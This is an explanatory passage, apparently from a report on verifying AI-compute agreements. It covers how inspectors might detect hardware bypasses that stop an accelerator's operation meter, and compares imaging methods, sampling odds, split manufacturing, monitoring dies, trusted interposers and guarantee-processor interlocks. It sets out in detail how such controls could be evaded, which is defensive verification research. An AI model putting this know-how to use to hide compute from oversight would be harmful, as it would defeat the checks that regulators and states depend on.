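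Ordinary images don't show such dopant changes, and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer, regards them as invisible to electron microscopes, X-rays and infrared light. Dorschel and colleagues, however, point to techniques that make dopant differences visible in an electron microscope, though they expect that imaging a whole die at uniformly high quality would be expensive and difficult. *Two Countermeasures* expresses similar doubts about large, modern designs. A verifier could reserve these techniques for the random number generator and the meter, which take up only a small part of the chip.

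Dopant changes are easier to find in the layout, where the regions to be implanted are drawn as shapes like everything else. Comparing the layout with the netlist should expose a transistor of the wrong type. The changes are harder to find when the layout is correct but the chip was doped differently.

In 2016, Yang and colleagues built a chip with a Trojan made from a very small analogue circuit. The circuit gathers electric charge when a chosen signal switches often, and acts once it has enough. Tests are unlikely to set it off, and a digital simulation doesn't represent the charge. But unlike a dopant change, the circuit takes up space and has its own shape, so a complete set of images should show it if the inspector compares them with an honest layout and checks the gaps between cells as well as the cells. If the designer had put the circuit in the layout, an engineer might notice that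 it matched nothing in the netlist.

### Looking through the back of a working chip

Delayering destroys the chips it examines, so a verifier can't use it to directly check the chips still in use. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a cheap way to inspect a chip without removing it from its circuit board. Silicon is transparent to light with a wavelength of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors can detect some of that light once someone removes the filter that normally blocks it. Huang shines infrared light through the back of the chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest layer of metal, using an exposure of several seconds. Similar work once relied on a laser-scanning microscope that cost about a million dollars.

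The method needs a chip with an exposed back. The backs of large accelerators usually face up, under the cooling system, so an inspector could probably reach them after some dismantling. The method won't work as well on the newest designs if metal covers the back, as in Intel's 18A process, which puts power wires there.

Each pixel in Huang's sharpest image is 1.13 micrometres wide. That is fine enough to count memory blocks and estimate their size, but too coarse to make out a single logic gate, which is about 0.8 micrometres tall on a 28-nanometre chip. An H100 has nearly 100 transistors per square micrometre, so at this resolution the toy bypass's thousand transistors would cover about eight pixels in an image of more than 600 million.

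Huang proposes combining infrared imaging with a chip self-test, and doesn't claim that infrared alone can find such small changes. The self-test mixes the chip's normal internal state into a checksum, so a Trojan would need extra circuits to fake the right answer. He calculates that a suitable test would make those circuits big enough to see. This is promising for a chip whose design the verifier trusts, but a dishonest designer would also write the self-test.

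Infrared imaging is probably most useful to a verifier for comparing large numbers of chips. A technician could photograph every accelerator in a data centre during maintenance and compare the pictures with those of the chips sent to the laboratory. A chip with its major blocks arranged differently would stand out, though one with only a few extra gates might not.

### X-rays

X-rays can pass through a whole chip and resolve much finer detail than infrared. In X-ray ptychography, a machine moves the chip through a narrow beam in tiny steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps the last. A detector records how the X-rays scatter at each step. A computer then does the job of a lens by working out an image that fits all the recordings. Researchers can repeat this from many angles to build a three-dimensional image that shows every layer in its position.

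The imaging needs very bright X-rays, which usually come from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. In 2017, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* reports that they first had to cut a pillar 11 micrometres wide out of the chip, so using this non-destructive imaging method still meant damaging the chip.

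A later technique, laminography, tilts the chip and removes the need to cut out a pillar. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes a test in which researchers scanned a 300-by-300-micrometre area of a 16-nanometre chip at low resolution, then chose a part to examine closely. The technology site HEXUS reports that the overview took 30 hours and the detailed scan another 60. It also reports that the chip had to be polished to a thickness of 20 micrometres, so it would be unlikely to go back into service.

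In 2024, the Swiss group reached a resolution of 4 nanometres on a chip from the 7-nanometre generation. The beam wobbled slightly, so they took many short exposures and used software to correct for the movement. Data collection took 40 hours, but Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) says an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce that to one. The narrowest wires on the H100 are probably around 15 nanometres wide, so this resolution should be fine enough to follow them.

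Area is a bigger obstacle. At the speed of the 2019 laminography overview, scanning one square millimetre would take two weeks and a full H100 about 31 years, and the images would be too coarse to identify the gates. Physics World suggested in 2017 that researchers would soon be able to image a half-millimetre square in under a minute. If they could do that for every view a three-dimensional scan needs, a small meter would be easy to inspect, but the published three-dimensional scans have been far slower.

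Several studies from 2026 improve the equipment or the software, but on older chips:

- Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, worked without a synchrotron. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, they imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours. An earlier detector had needed about 240 hours. Their resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres is much too coarse for a modern accelerator's transistors.
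- *BeST* (2026) reports a new way to reconstruct images from synchrotron data. The researchers tried it on a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller and obtained a picture made of cubes 8.8 nanometres across.
- *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) includes X-ray scans of an NVIDIA accelerator, the Tesla P100 from 2016, at resolutions of 0.7 and 1.28 micrometres. Such scans show the package and the connections between its parts, so they could help rule out an extra die hidden beside the accelerator, but they can't show transistors.

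The sample still exists after an X-ray scan, so the other side in a dispute can examine the same piece of silicon. This could be an important advantage over delayering, which leaves only images that a designer accused of cheating could say the inspectors had faked.

### How many chips to sample

The verifier can't take every chip apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest random samples of about one finished device in 1,000. If each chip has a probability *p* of selection and *n* chips contain the bypass, the probability of selecting at least one of them is:

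1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

Aarne and Petrie use the same formula, although they describe it in a footnote as the probability of selecting none. With *p* = 1/1,000 and 1,000 altered chips, the verifier has a 63 per cent chance of selecting at least one.

Selecting an altered chip isn't the same as recognising it. If the laboratory notices the alteration with probability *r*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pr*)*ⁿ*. Aarne and Petrie also say that the expensive imaging might cover only some of the sampled chips, which reduces the sampling rate for anything that only imaging can find. The table shows the chance of catching at least one altered chip:

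| Altered chips | All sampled chips imaged, perfect recognition | All imaged, 50% recognition | One in ten imaged, perfect recognition | One in ten imaged, 50% recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.3% | 63% | 39% |

At the rate assumed for the toy meter, 10,000 altered chips could do 10²⁵ hidden operations in 29 days, and 1,000 would need about 290 days. Sampling one chip in 1,000 would therefore strongly deter a quick violation if the laboratory imaged every sampled chip. This would use up 100 chips from a fleet of 100,000 accelerators. At $30,000 each, they would cost $3 million, or 0.1% of the fleet's $3 billion cost.

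These figures are based on the assumption that recognition failures are independent from chip to chip. Dust might hide the bypass on one chip and not the next, but the same method would probably miss a look-alike cell every time, so imaging more chips would hardly help.

If every chip has the bypass, any chip the verifier picks will contain it. Detection then depends entirely on whether the laboratory recognises the bypass and whether the layout used for comparison accurately represents the reviewed design. It would make more sense to examine two or three chips very thoroughly, using different methods and laboratories, than to give a hundred chips the same inspection.

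The odds also depend on an unbiased sample. The verifier should choose serial numbers at random after the designer has installed the chips, and collect those chips from the racks itself. A designer that saw the list in advance could swap the chips. It might also claim that a selected chip had failed and been scrapped, so the operator should have to keep broken chips for inspection. The verifier should also sample replacement chips that arrive later.

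### Whether to check chips afterwards or watch them being made

Researchers disagree about how far a verifier should rely on inspecting leading-edge chips after manufacture. Harack and colleagues are confident that states could verify rules about computing in data centres within a few years, with a serious effort. But one scheme they describe relies on narrow-purpose verification hardware, which states would build and install in the data centres, and on a separate data centre that both sides had verified. That makes sense if finished accelerators are too hard to verify. The verification hardware could also be made on an older process, on which the Bochum team found every planted change.

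Baker and colleagues see a larger role for the accelerator itself and outline options for detecting hardware backdoors on a large scale. Delayering sampled chips in parallel would suit this approach because it shortens the wait without a faster microscope. However, they still consider matching a scanned layout to its source code an unsolved problem. The published experiments support that caution, since the Bochum team's method missed half of the swaps on a 28-nanometre chip, which is several generations behind current accelerators.

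Aarne and Petrie would start earlier, by supervising production. Their proposal is mainly for guarantee processors, the separate chips that would watch an accelerator. Where feasible, the factory's machines would be locked to the approved design, and an international body would have to authorise making anything else. The site might have security cameras and a representative from each rival bloc. A party other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and finished devices would travel in tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would then test a random sample of devices and image some of them in detail.

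Supervising the factory and imaging a random sample of chips is more convincing than imaging alone. To put altered chips into use, a cheater would have to get past the people watching the factory and also avoid having an altered chip sampled. Supervision could catch a second layout before the foundry made any chips from it. It would not catch a bypass in the approved design, which reviewers would still have to find.

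Supervising the production of accelerators would be harder. TSMC makes chips for many competing customers in the same buildings, and those customers would object to foreign inspectors seeing their products. Aarne and Petrie also want each customer to receive a random mixture of devices, so that nobody can arrange to buy a compromised batch. This safeguard would be much less effective if Google made a TPU only for its own data centres, because every chip would go to Google.

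## Split manufacturing and whom it protects

Split manufacturing is an alternative to supervising a factory, and is meant to stop it from altering chips by keeping it from learning what it is making. One factory makes a chip's transistors and lowest wires, another adds the upper wires, and neither receives the files for the whole circuit. The technique was invented for honest designers who distrust a factory, so its usefulness has to be reconsidered when the designer is the suspect.

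### How two factories make one chip

Split manufacturing offered American chip companies a way to use advanced factories abroad without showing them the whole design. A white paper from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities brought the idea to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, in about 2006. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces it from there to IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies and launched the Trusted Integrated Chips programme to develop it. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) dates IARPA's proposal to 2011.

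The work normally goes as follows:

1. The designer completes the layout and divides it at one of the metal layers, producing a lower file and an upper file.
2. An advanced but untrusted factory (the transistor factory) uses the lower file to make the transistors and the lowest wires, usually up to the third metal layer.
3. It ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted factory with older equipment (the wiring factory).
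4. The wiring factory lines up its masks with the exposed metal and adds the remaining layers from the upper file.

*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) explains that the work can be divided this way because only the transistors and lowest wires need an advanced factory. The upper wires are thicker and easier to print. The factory that adds the upper wires has to be trustworthy because it has both the unfinished wafers and the design file for the upper layers, and could work out the whole circuit by taking a wafer apart.

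Perez and Pagliarini report that several teams have made working chips this way, with almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5 per cent. But the two factories' processes have to be compatible. Each via that the wiring factory adds must land on a wire below it with some metal to spare on both sides. For a via of width *v* and a margin of *m* on each side, the wire must be at least *v* + 2*m* wide. A factory whose smallest via is 50 nanometres wide, with a 10-nanometre margin, would need a wire at least 70 nanometres wide, which is probably more than four times the width of the narrowest wires on an H100.

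An older factory could therefore take over an accelerator only at the higher layers, where the wires are wide enough for it to make. By then, the transistor factory would already have made, and seen, most of the connections. Splitting the work at a lower layer would hide more of them, but the wiring factory would have to be almost as advanced as the transistor factory. It may also require redesigning the chip's ready-made parts, since standard cells typically use two metal layers and memory blocks four or five.

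### How much a factory can work out

To target the toy counter with a Trojan, a factory has to find the counter among the gates it is making. Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues (2013), in *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing*, measure how well the missing wires prevent this. They call a chip *k*-secure if, for every gate, at least *k* gates look to the factory equally likely to be that gate. A factory looking for the gate that advances the counter would have at best a 1 in 2 chance of picking it on a 2-secure chip, and 1 in 100 on a 100-secure chip. It could alter all the candidates, but that would take more changes and might stop the chip from working.

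This guarantee is clear, but making a small test circuit even 2-secure more than doubled the length of its wires. If a circuit has only one gate of a particular type, moving wires can't make it 2-secure, because no other gate can be mistaken for that one, so the designer would have to add dummy gates. Checking *k* also soon takes too much computing, even for small circuits.

Most designers would prefer to divide an ordinary layout, but the factory can sometimes guess the connections it isn't given, because design software tends to place connected gates close together. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri showed this in 2013 with an attack that, according to Perez and Pagliarini, recovered 96 per cent of the hidden connections on average. The circuits were small, averaging about 1,300 gates, and consisted of separate blocks with few wires between them. When other researchers tried the same attack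 on a circuit of about 94,000 gates without such blocks, it recovered less than 1 per cent.

Later attacks did better on circuits of that kind. Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trained a neural network on nine layouts and used it to predict the missing wires in others. It recovered 66 per cent of the connections on average when the division came after the third metal layer, and 11 per cent when it came after the first. These averages leave out the circuits on which an older attack, used for comparison, ran out of time. Those were mostly the largest, and the network did much worse on them. The table shows how strongly the results depend on circuit size and on where the division falls:

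| Gates in circuit | Division after metal layer | Hidden connections recovered | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,500 | Not stated | 94% | Rajendran and colleagues |
| About 3,500 | 3 | 72% | Li and colleagues |
| About 3,500 | 1 | 11% | Li and colleagues |
| About 94,000 | 3 | 24% | Li and colleagues |
| About 94,000 | 1 | 5% | Li and colleagues |
| About 847,000 | 4 | 3% | Zhang and colleagues |
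| About 847,000 | 2 | 5% | Magaña and colleagues |

These figures suggest that a factory couldn't reconstruct an accelerator, which has billions of gates, but it wouldn't need to reconstruct all of it to attack the meter. A counter is a regular structure with many short wires between neighbouring gates, so much of it might be recognisable in the lower layers. Partial answers can help too. In the circuit with 847,000 gates, Magaña and colleagues recovered few connections outright, but one of their methods put the right connection on a shortlist 82 per cent of the time. A large foundry would also have far more than nine layouts to learn from.

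A factory with a working copy of the chip can do even better. Perez and Pagliarini list attacks that recovered a circuit that behaves exactly like the original, even at 94,000 gates. In these attacks, the attacker checks guesses against a finished chip. A factory wouldn't have one during the first production run but could easily get one before the second.

Researchers have proposed many defences, with mixed results. Patnaik (2018), in *Concerted Wire Lifting*, reports that Rajendran and colleagues' remedy slowed circuits by 25 per cent and still let an attacker recover 87 per cent of the connections. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) reports that a later attack by Wang and colleagues defeated most earlier protection schemes.

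A factory can insert some Trojans without understanding the circuit. Shi, Tehranipoor and Forte (2019), in *Obfuscated Built-In Self-Authentication With Secure and Efficient Wire-Lifting*, say that split manufacturing fails to stop these untargeted Trojans. A factory that only wanted chips to fail early could put one almost anywhere. This weakness matters less for a meter, because a bypass has to interfere with the count while leaving the rest of the chip working.

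### Why the designer is unaffected

Split manufacturing is meant to keep a factory from aiming a Trojan at the meter. The argument for it assumes that the factory would have to know which gates belong to the meter, and that it can't find out from the lower layers alone. The first premise seems sound, and the second is true to some extent, depending on the size of the circuit and where the designer divides it.

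Neither premise applies to a designer who wants a bypass:

1. The designer drew every layer, so it knows which gates belong to the meter.
2. It can put the bypass in the layout before dividing the layout into two files.
3. Each factory then receives part of the bypass along with its part of everything else, and makes it accurately.
4. The finished chip matches the complete layout, bypass included.

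In the toy meter, the transistor factory would make the comparator that recognises the secret pattern, and the wiring factory might add the wire that connects the comparator to the counter. Neither would have reason to object, and each would be less likely than an ordinary foundry to notice that the comparator served no purpose. In its ordinary form, split manufacturing gives a verifier almost no protection against the designer and slightly reduces the number of people who might become suspicious.

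Split manufacturing could still protect the verifier from a foundry acting alone. But if the designer and the foundry cooperate, perhaps because one state controls both, the designer can give the foundry the file for the upper layers. Perez and Pagliarini discuss a similar case, in which somebody inside the design company leaks the complete netlist to the foundry. They say it could be argued that split manufacturing then "virtually stops making sense".

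Imeson and colleagues' scheme is stronger in this respect, because they designed it to work even against a factory that knows the complete circuit. Such a factory knows that the chip has a counter but not which of *k* similar-looking gates controls it. The designer chose the arrangement, so it knows which gate controls the counter and could tell the factory.

### A wiring factory chosen by the verifier

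Split manufacturing becomes more useful if the verifier chooses the factory that adds the upper wires. This factory would compare the designer's file for the upper wires with the layout that the auditors reviewed, and refuse to make the wires if the two differed. The verifier would then know that the upper wires followed the reviewed layout on every chip from that factory, whereas taking chips apart can check only a sample.

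This would prevent one fairly cheap way of cheating. Chip companies often correct mistakes by changing only the wires, and they include spare gates in the layout for that purpose. A dishonest designer could use the same practice to make two kinds of chip from identical transistors, one whose counter receives signals from all the matrix units and one whose counter receives them from only half. If the difference were in the upper wires, the designer would have to send the verifier's factory a second file.

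The lower layers would be no more trustworthy than before. The toy bypass needs few transistors and only short wires, so a designer could fit all of it below the split. However, the wiring factory would have a good opportunity to inspect the wafers, because they arrive before the upper layers are added. If the split came after the first metal layer, an electron microscope could scan that layer without any polishing. Scanning a small meter would take about an hour, which is practical for a few chips in each batch. Engineers would have to confirm that the beam didn't damage the transistors, and inspectors would still have to take some chips apart to see what lay beneath the metal.

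The designer could also avoid the wiring factory by having TSMC finish some of the wafers, since TSMC can make the upper wires too. The verifier would need a way to recognise chips that its own factory had finished, such as a serial number in the upper layers, and would have to check for it in the data centre.

The main obstacle is getting two leading companies to cooperate. In 2020, Perez and Pagliarini wrote that split manufacturing was not part of the normal supply chain, and that foundries with compatible processes and a willingness to work together were hard to find. Finding them for leading accelerators is probably no easier in 2026. TSMC would have to share details of its process with a competitor, and the two companies might disagree about who was to blame for faulty chips. Only a few companies can print the finest wires, so the designer might already use every factory the verifier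 could choose.

### A monitoring die made by a trusted party

The verifier could instead leave the accelerator's production unchanged and add a second die to monitor the accelerator. Ted Huffmire, Jonathan Valamehr, Timothy Sherwood and colleagues developed this approach from around 2010, in a project for the US National Science Foundation. Their design stacks an ordinary processor and a separate security die, joined by vertical metal posts. According to CPS-VO's *3D Security*, different factories can make the two dies, so the security functions can be an option for customers who need them.

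The researchers used detailed simulations and prototypes to assess the technology, including the heat it would produce. They also designed circuits that let the security die override the processor's normal communication and control channels, according to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. The security die can therefore block activity as well as observe it.

For a governance meter, a party the verifier trusts would design a separate die and have it made in a factory the verifier also trusts. The die would contain the counter and the key that signs its reports, and the accelerator would signal the die each time a matrix unit completed an operation. This would be substantially better than a meter inside the accelerator, because the accelerator's designer would not write the counter's RTL or have an opportunity to copy the key.

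But the designer would still control which signals reached the monitoring die. In the original research, the processor needed small modifications to connect it to the security die, and in an accelerator the designer would make them. If the toy pattern suppressed the signal before it reached the post, the monitoring die would work correctly but report too low a total. Auditors would have to trace the wires back from each post, as they would for an open root of trust that might be a decoy.

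The ability to override channels offers a partial solution. If every result had to pass through the monitoring die on its way to memory, the die could count the results itself and wouldn't depend on the designer's signal. This design, which is close to a guarantee processor, would require many more posts, might slow the accelerator, and would miss any undocumented arithmetic circuit with its own route to memory.

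Making the security die optional suits ordinary customers, but it would also let a developer avoid the meter by using accelerators without the die. The verifier would have to check that each chip in the data centre had its security die, or insist on a design that couldn't run without one.

Factories already stack dies in large numbers. AMD's MI300X accelerator, released in 2023, has computing dies on top of base dies that handle communication. AMD designed both kinds, and TSMC makes them. To add a monitoring die from another party, the designer would have to provide matching connection points, and a foundry or packaging firm would have to bond a die that it hadn't made. This is less demanding than asking TSMC to hand over half-finished wafers, but it still depends on the designer's help. A die on top of a 700-watt accelerator would also interfere with its cooling.

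### Chiplets and the silicon beneath them

Many accelerators now consist of several dies side by side in one package. Engineers call dies made for this purpose chiplets. The dies often sit on an interposer, a flat piece of silicon whose wires connect them. In an H100, for example, an interposer connects NVIDIA's processor die to stacks of memory from other companies.

In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) describe another form of split manufacturing that 2.5D packaging allows. If one factory makes the chiplets and another makes the interposer, the chiplet factory never sees how the chiplets connect, which again protects the designer from a factory. They also say that in a typical product today, one company designs nearly all the chiplets and a second company makes them. A bypass could be in any of those chiplets, and dividing the product among several dies wouldn't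 expose it.

Their main proposal is more relevant to a verifier. They would put security circuits in the interposer, which a trusted factory could make on an old, inexpensive 65- or 90-nanometre process. The circuits would check each chiplet's requests to use memory and block any that broke the rules. A chiplet couldn't use another's identity, because the circuits that identify it would be in the interposer. The chiplets would need no changes.

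One set of these checks reduced the performance of a 64-core processor design by about 4 per cent on average. The circuits filled less than 3 per cent of the interposer, so few manufacturing defects would fall on them. Moving some functions from the chiplets to the interposer also reduced the system's total silicon area by 18.5 per cent. These results are encouraging, but they come from the researchers' own earlier work, and the test programs were for general-purpose processors. An H100 moves more than three terabytes a second to and from its memory, and nobody has shown that a 65-nanometre interposer could check traffic at that rate.

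Williams and colleagues also explain why the trusted part should be the interposer rather than an extra chiplet. A security chiplet can monitor only the traffic that the network between the chiplets delivers to it, and a Trojan in that network could route traffic around it. If a regulator gave Google a security chiplet to put on Google's own interposer, Google would control which traffic reached the chiplet. If the regulator supplied the interposer instead, everything going into or out of the computing dies would have to pass through the regulator's silicon.

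The interposer still couldn't count operations directly, because a matrix multiplication takes place inside a single die. It could count the data moving in and out, but that only loosely indicates the amount of computing. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers could move as little as 100 megabytes across the interposer if the computing die kept everything it needed, or more than 17 gigabytes if the die fetched both input blocks again for every matrix operation. A trusted interposer therefore couldn't replace the meter, but it could provide a useful check on it, or block data to an accelerator that had used up its allowance.

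The packaging is in mass production in 2026, but the interposer beneath an accelerator such as the H100 contains only wires. Adding an outsider's circuits would mean redesigning the package and giving the outsider details of every connection. As with the monitoring die, this would require the designer's agreement.

### Trusted foundries

A more traditional approach is to use a factory that the customer can trust. The US Defense Department has run a trusted-foundry programme since 2004, which approves factories whose staff, buildings and handling of designs meet its security rules. This gives a customer good reason to think that the factory will make exactly the layout it receives, including the toy bypass if the layout contains it. Such factories have also usually been less advanced than the leading commercial ones, and Perez and Pagliarini say that owning an advanced foundry no longer makes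 economic sense for most design companies.

A trusted foundry would be more useful for making the verifier's own parts. The monitoring die and the interposer could both use an older process, and Williams and colleagues consider it "highly realistic" to have a trusted domestic factory make the interposer. But a domestic factory would be a problem for an agreement between rival states, because a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust a factory that the US government had approved. The two sides would probably need to supervise production jointly, as Aarne and Petrie propose for guarantee processors.

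## Designs that need less trust in the designer

An accelerator with 80 billion transistors is too large to verify completely, so some engineers have looked for designs that would not mislead the verifier even if most of the chip were built to do so. One approach puts every function the verifier relies on into a part small enough for outsiders to examine in full. Another adds a part from a different maker that would expose a false report. A monitoring die stacked on the accelerator partly follows both approaches.

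How much this helps depends on what the small part can check. For a governance meter, the small part has to detect arithmetic that the accelerator does but doesn't report, which is harder than detecting a wrong answer.

### A guarantee processor on the data path

In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), Petrie and Aarne (2025) give the most detailed account of a guarantee processor, which would be a small processor with a published design. In the version they consider most robust, it controls an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The verifier can then treat the accelerator as a black box, because recording its inputs and outputs doesn't require the designer's RTL.

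Their main example is a count of the operations behind a trained model when the training runs on many accelerators:

1. The operator switches the accelerators off for long enough to clear their memories. When they restart, each interlock creates a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Their guarantee processors exchange encryption keys, so no other accelerator can read the data.
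3. When an accelerator sends data, its interlock attaches a log of every accelerator whose work could have contributed to that data, with the number of operations each has done.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log. If an accelerator is already there, the interlock keeps the higher number.
5. When a result leaves the cluster, a guarantee processor signs a certificate containing the log.

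Separate log entries for each accelerator prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its own result back. If each interlock kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which a 100-gigabyte-per-second network connection could send in a third of a millisecond.

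A developer might try to hide earlier training by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as ordinary training data. The interlock would therefore record a digest of everything that came from outside the cluster. An auditor could inspect that data, or the rules could impose a delay before anyone used it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by restarting.

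### What the interlock can count

The calculation depends on the number that each interlock enters for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne assume that this number is available, perhaps from the accelerator's performance counters, the programs it runs or its power use. If the number came from the toy meter, the secret pattern would still stop the count, and the interlocks would pass the false number around the cluster.

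An interlock can record from the traffic alone how many bytes went in and out, when, and between which accelerators. This would make it hard for a developer to pass off one large training run as many unrelated small jobs. But the interlock, like a trusted interposer, couldn't determine the number of multiplications from the traffic.

The verifier could avoid relying on the accelerator's count by assuming that every connected accelerator runs at full speed all the time. An H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a developer who sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ would use up its allowance two and a half times as fast as it should. In return, the designer would have to disclose much less about the chip. The designer could still cheat by hiding extra arithmetic circuits, but a useful number of them would fill a large area of the die, so inspectors would find them much more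 easily than a thousand-transistor bypass.

Petrie and Aarne prefer a method in which the developer declares each operation and its result, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the operations. They want this processor to have about as much computing power as one of the 192 main processing units in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerator. If it checked one declared operation in 192, and 1,000 of the declared results were false, it would have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one false result.

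But an accelerator could do all the declared work correctly and also do undeclared work. The guarantee processor could search the accelerator's memory for unexplained data, though it would have to read the memory through other components. Petrie and Aarne concede that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake those readings, and a dishonest designer would be particularly well placed to do so.

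The log can also leave out work that nobody tried to hide. An accelerator might generate a thousand practice answers for a model to learn from and send only the ten best. Petrie and Aarne note that operations used to produce messages that are never sent may be missing from the total. Anyone writing a rule about training would have to decide whether those operations count.

### How much traffic it has to handle

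An interlock that can't keep up with the accelerator will slow it down. The table gives Petrie and Aarne's figures for an H100, including their rough estimate of the computing power needed to encrypt all the traffic. The last column shows what an interlock on each connection would miss.

| Connection | Traffic per second | Encryption, as a share of the chip's computing power | Work the interlock can't observe |
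|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to its own memory | 3,000 GB | 11% | Calculations between memory accesses |
| NVLink, to nearby accelerators | 900 GB | 3% | Everything inside one accelerator and its memory |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% | Everything inside a group of directly linked accelerators |

Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with the network interface controller, the component that connects accelerators to the wider network. Current models can handle and encrypt up to 100 gigabytes of data a second. A company other than the accelerator's designer can also supply the controller, as Amazon does for its racks of NVIDIA accelerators.

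Placing the interlocks at the network controllers makes sense for NVIDIA's systems but not for Google's. One of NVIDIA's standard racks links 72 Blackwell accelerators directly, so the network controllers carry only traffic entering or leaving the rack. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, those accelerators would need 11 years to do 10²⁵ operations. Blackwell is faster than that, but a rack working in secret would still take years. A full pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs links 9,216 chips directly and would take a month at the same rate per chip. To observe a TPU training run, the interlocks would have to sit on the links between the TPUs, which Google designs.

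The proposal is also a long way from deployment. Petrie and Aarne estimated that designing a suitable guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, perhaps starting from an open root of trust such as OpenTitan. If chip designers then built it into their accelerators, the new chips would take another 3.7 to 7.9 years, counted from when the designers started work, to displace older ones at the leading developers. Adding the parts to existing accelerators would be quicker. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use and isn't an interlock.

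### Two processors that have to agree

An interlock makes the guarantee processor an obvious target for a bypass. In the third part of the series, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs of states could each supply a guarantee processor. Both processors would follow the same specification, everything would pass through both, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed.

A bypass in only one processor would then be useless. If the American processor stopped counting when it received a secret pattern, the Chinese one would keep counting, and the mismatch would lock the device. To hide any computing, the blocs would have to put matching bypasses in both processors. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that countries outside the two blocs would have to trust the blocs not to collude. Those countries might well worry, since both blocs could benefit from exceeding a limit that everyone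 else obeyed.

The circuit that compares the outputs also has to work. If it always signalled a match, and the device then used the American processor's total, an American bypass would succeed. Aarne and Petrie would protect this circuit with an enclosure that both sides trust, or with two nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. Comparing two 64-bit totals takes a few hundred gates at most, so both sides could prove the logic correct and examine the circuit under a microscope.

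A meter that only reports might not need this circuit. Each processor could sign its own total, and inspectors could compare the two later. The device itself has to compare them only if it must lock immediately. Locking would also let either bloc disable the other's accelerators by supplying a processor that deliberately disagreed. Petrie and Aarne mention a majority vote among three processors, which would stop any one of them from locking the device alone, but the blocs would have to agree on a third supplier.

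In Aarne and Petrie's example, adding a second processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent of the accelerator's cost. It would protect the verifier from a guarantee processor built to misreport. But if both processors received their count from the same accelerator, and that accelerator was built to misreport, both would give the same wrong number.

### Checking a fast chip's answers with a slow one

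A slow chip can check some calculations much faster than it could do them. Suppose an accelerator returns C as the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, A and B. The slow chip picks a column *x* of 4,096 random numbers, multiplies B by *x* and then A by the result, and compares the answer with C multiplied by *x*. This takes about 100 million operations instead of 137 billion, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail if the random numbers come from a large range. Accelerators round their results, so a practical check would have to tolerate small differences.

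Wahby, Howald and colleagues, in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), extend this idea to calculations with many steps. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip designed for a particular job. In their system, Zebra, a fast untrusted chip does the calculation and a slower trusted chip questions it about the result. The calculation has to consist of layers of additions and multiplications. The check runs backwards through them:

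1. The fast chip returns its answer.
2. The trusted chip asks randomly chosen questions that turn the claim about the final layer into a claim about the layer before it.
3. They repeat this for each earlier layer until the claim concerns only the original inputs, which the trusted chip has and can check for itself.

The formula gives a chance of less than 1 in 10¹⁵ of accepting a wrong answer for 20 layers of 16,384 gates each, with the 61-bit numbers used in some of the hardware tests. This holds however powerful the fast chip is, even if its designer was malicious.

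The cost is very high. Wahby and colleagues designed circuits for both chips, but estimated the costs from simulations and published measurements without manufacturing either. They assumed a 350-nanometre process for the trusted chip, which was advanced in the mid-1990s, and a 7-nanometre process for the fast one. The table shows their results for a mathematical transform used in signal processing, with the energy costs for each chip added together:

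| Size of transform | Energy used by trusted chip | Energy used by fast chip | Time per transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 points | 380 microjoules | 0.7 microjoules | 3.1 microseconds |
| 1,024 points | 2,700 microjoules | 16 microjoules | 20 microseconds |
| 8,192 points | 17,100 microjoules | 220 microjoules | 133 microseconds |

At 1,024 points, the pair used about as many resources as the trusted chip doing the transform alone. On larger transforms, the pair was two to three times more efficient. Wahby and colleagues found that their approach is worthwhile only if the fast chip's process is more than a decade ahead of the trusted chip's and the calculation has tens of thousands of operations. Even then, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the calculation on the fast chip without a proof.

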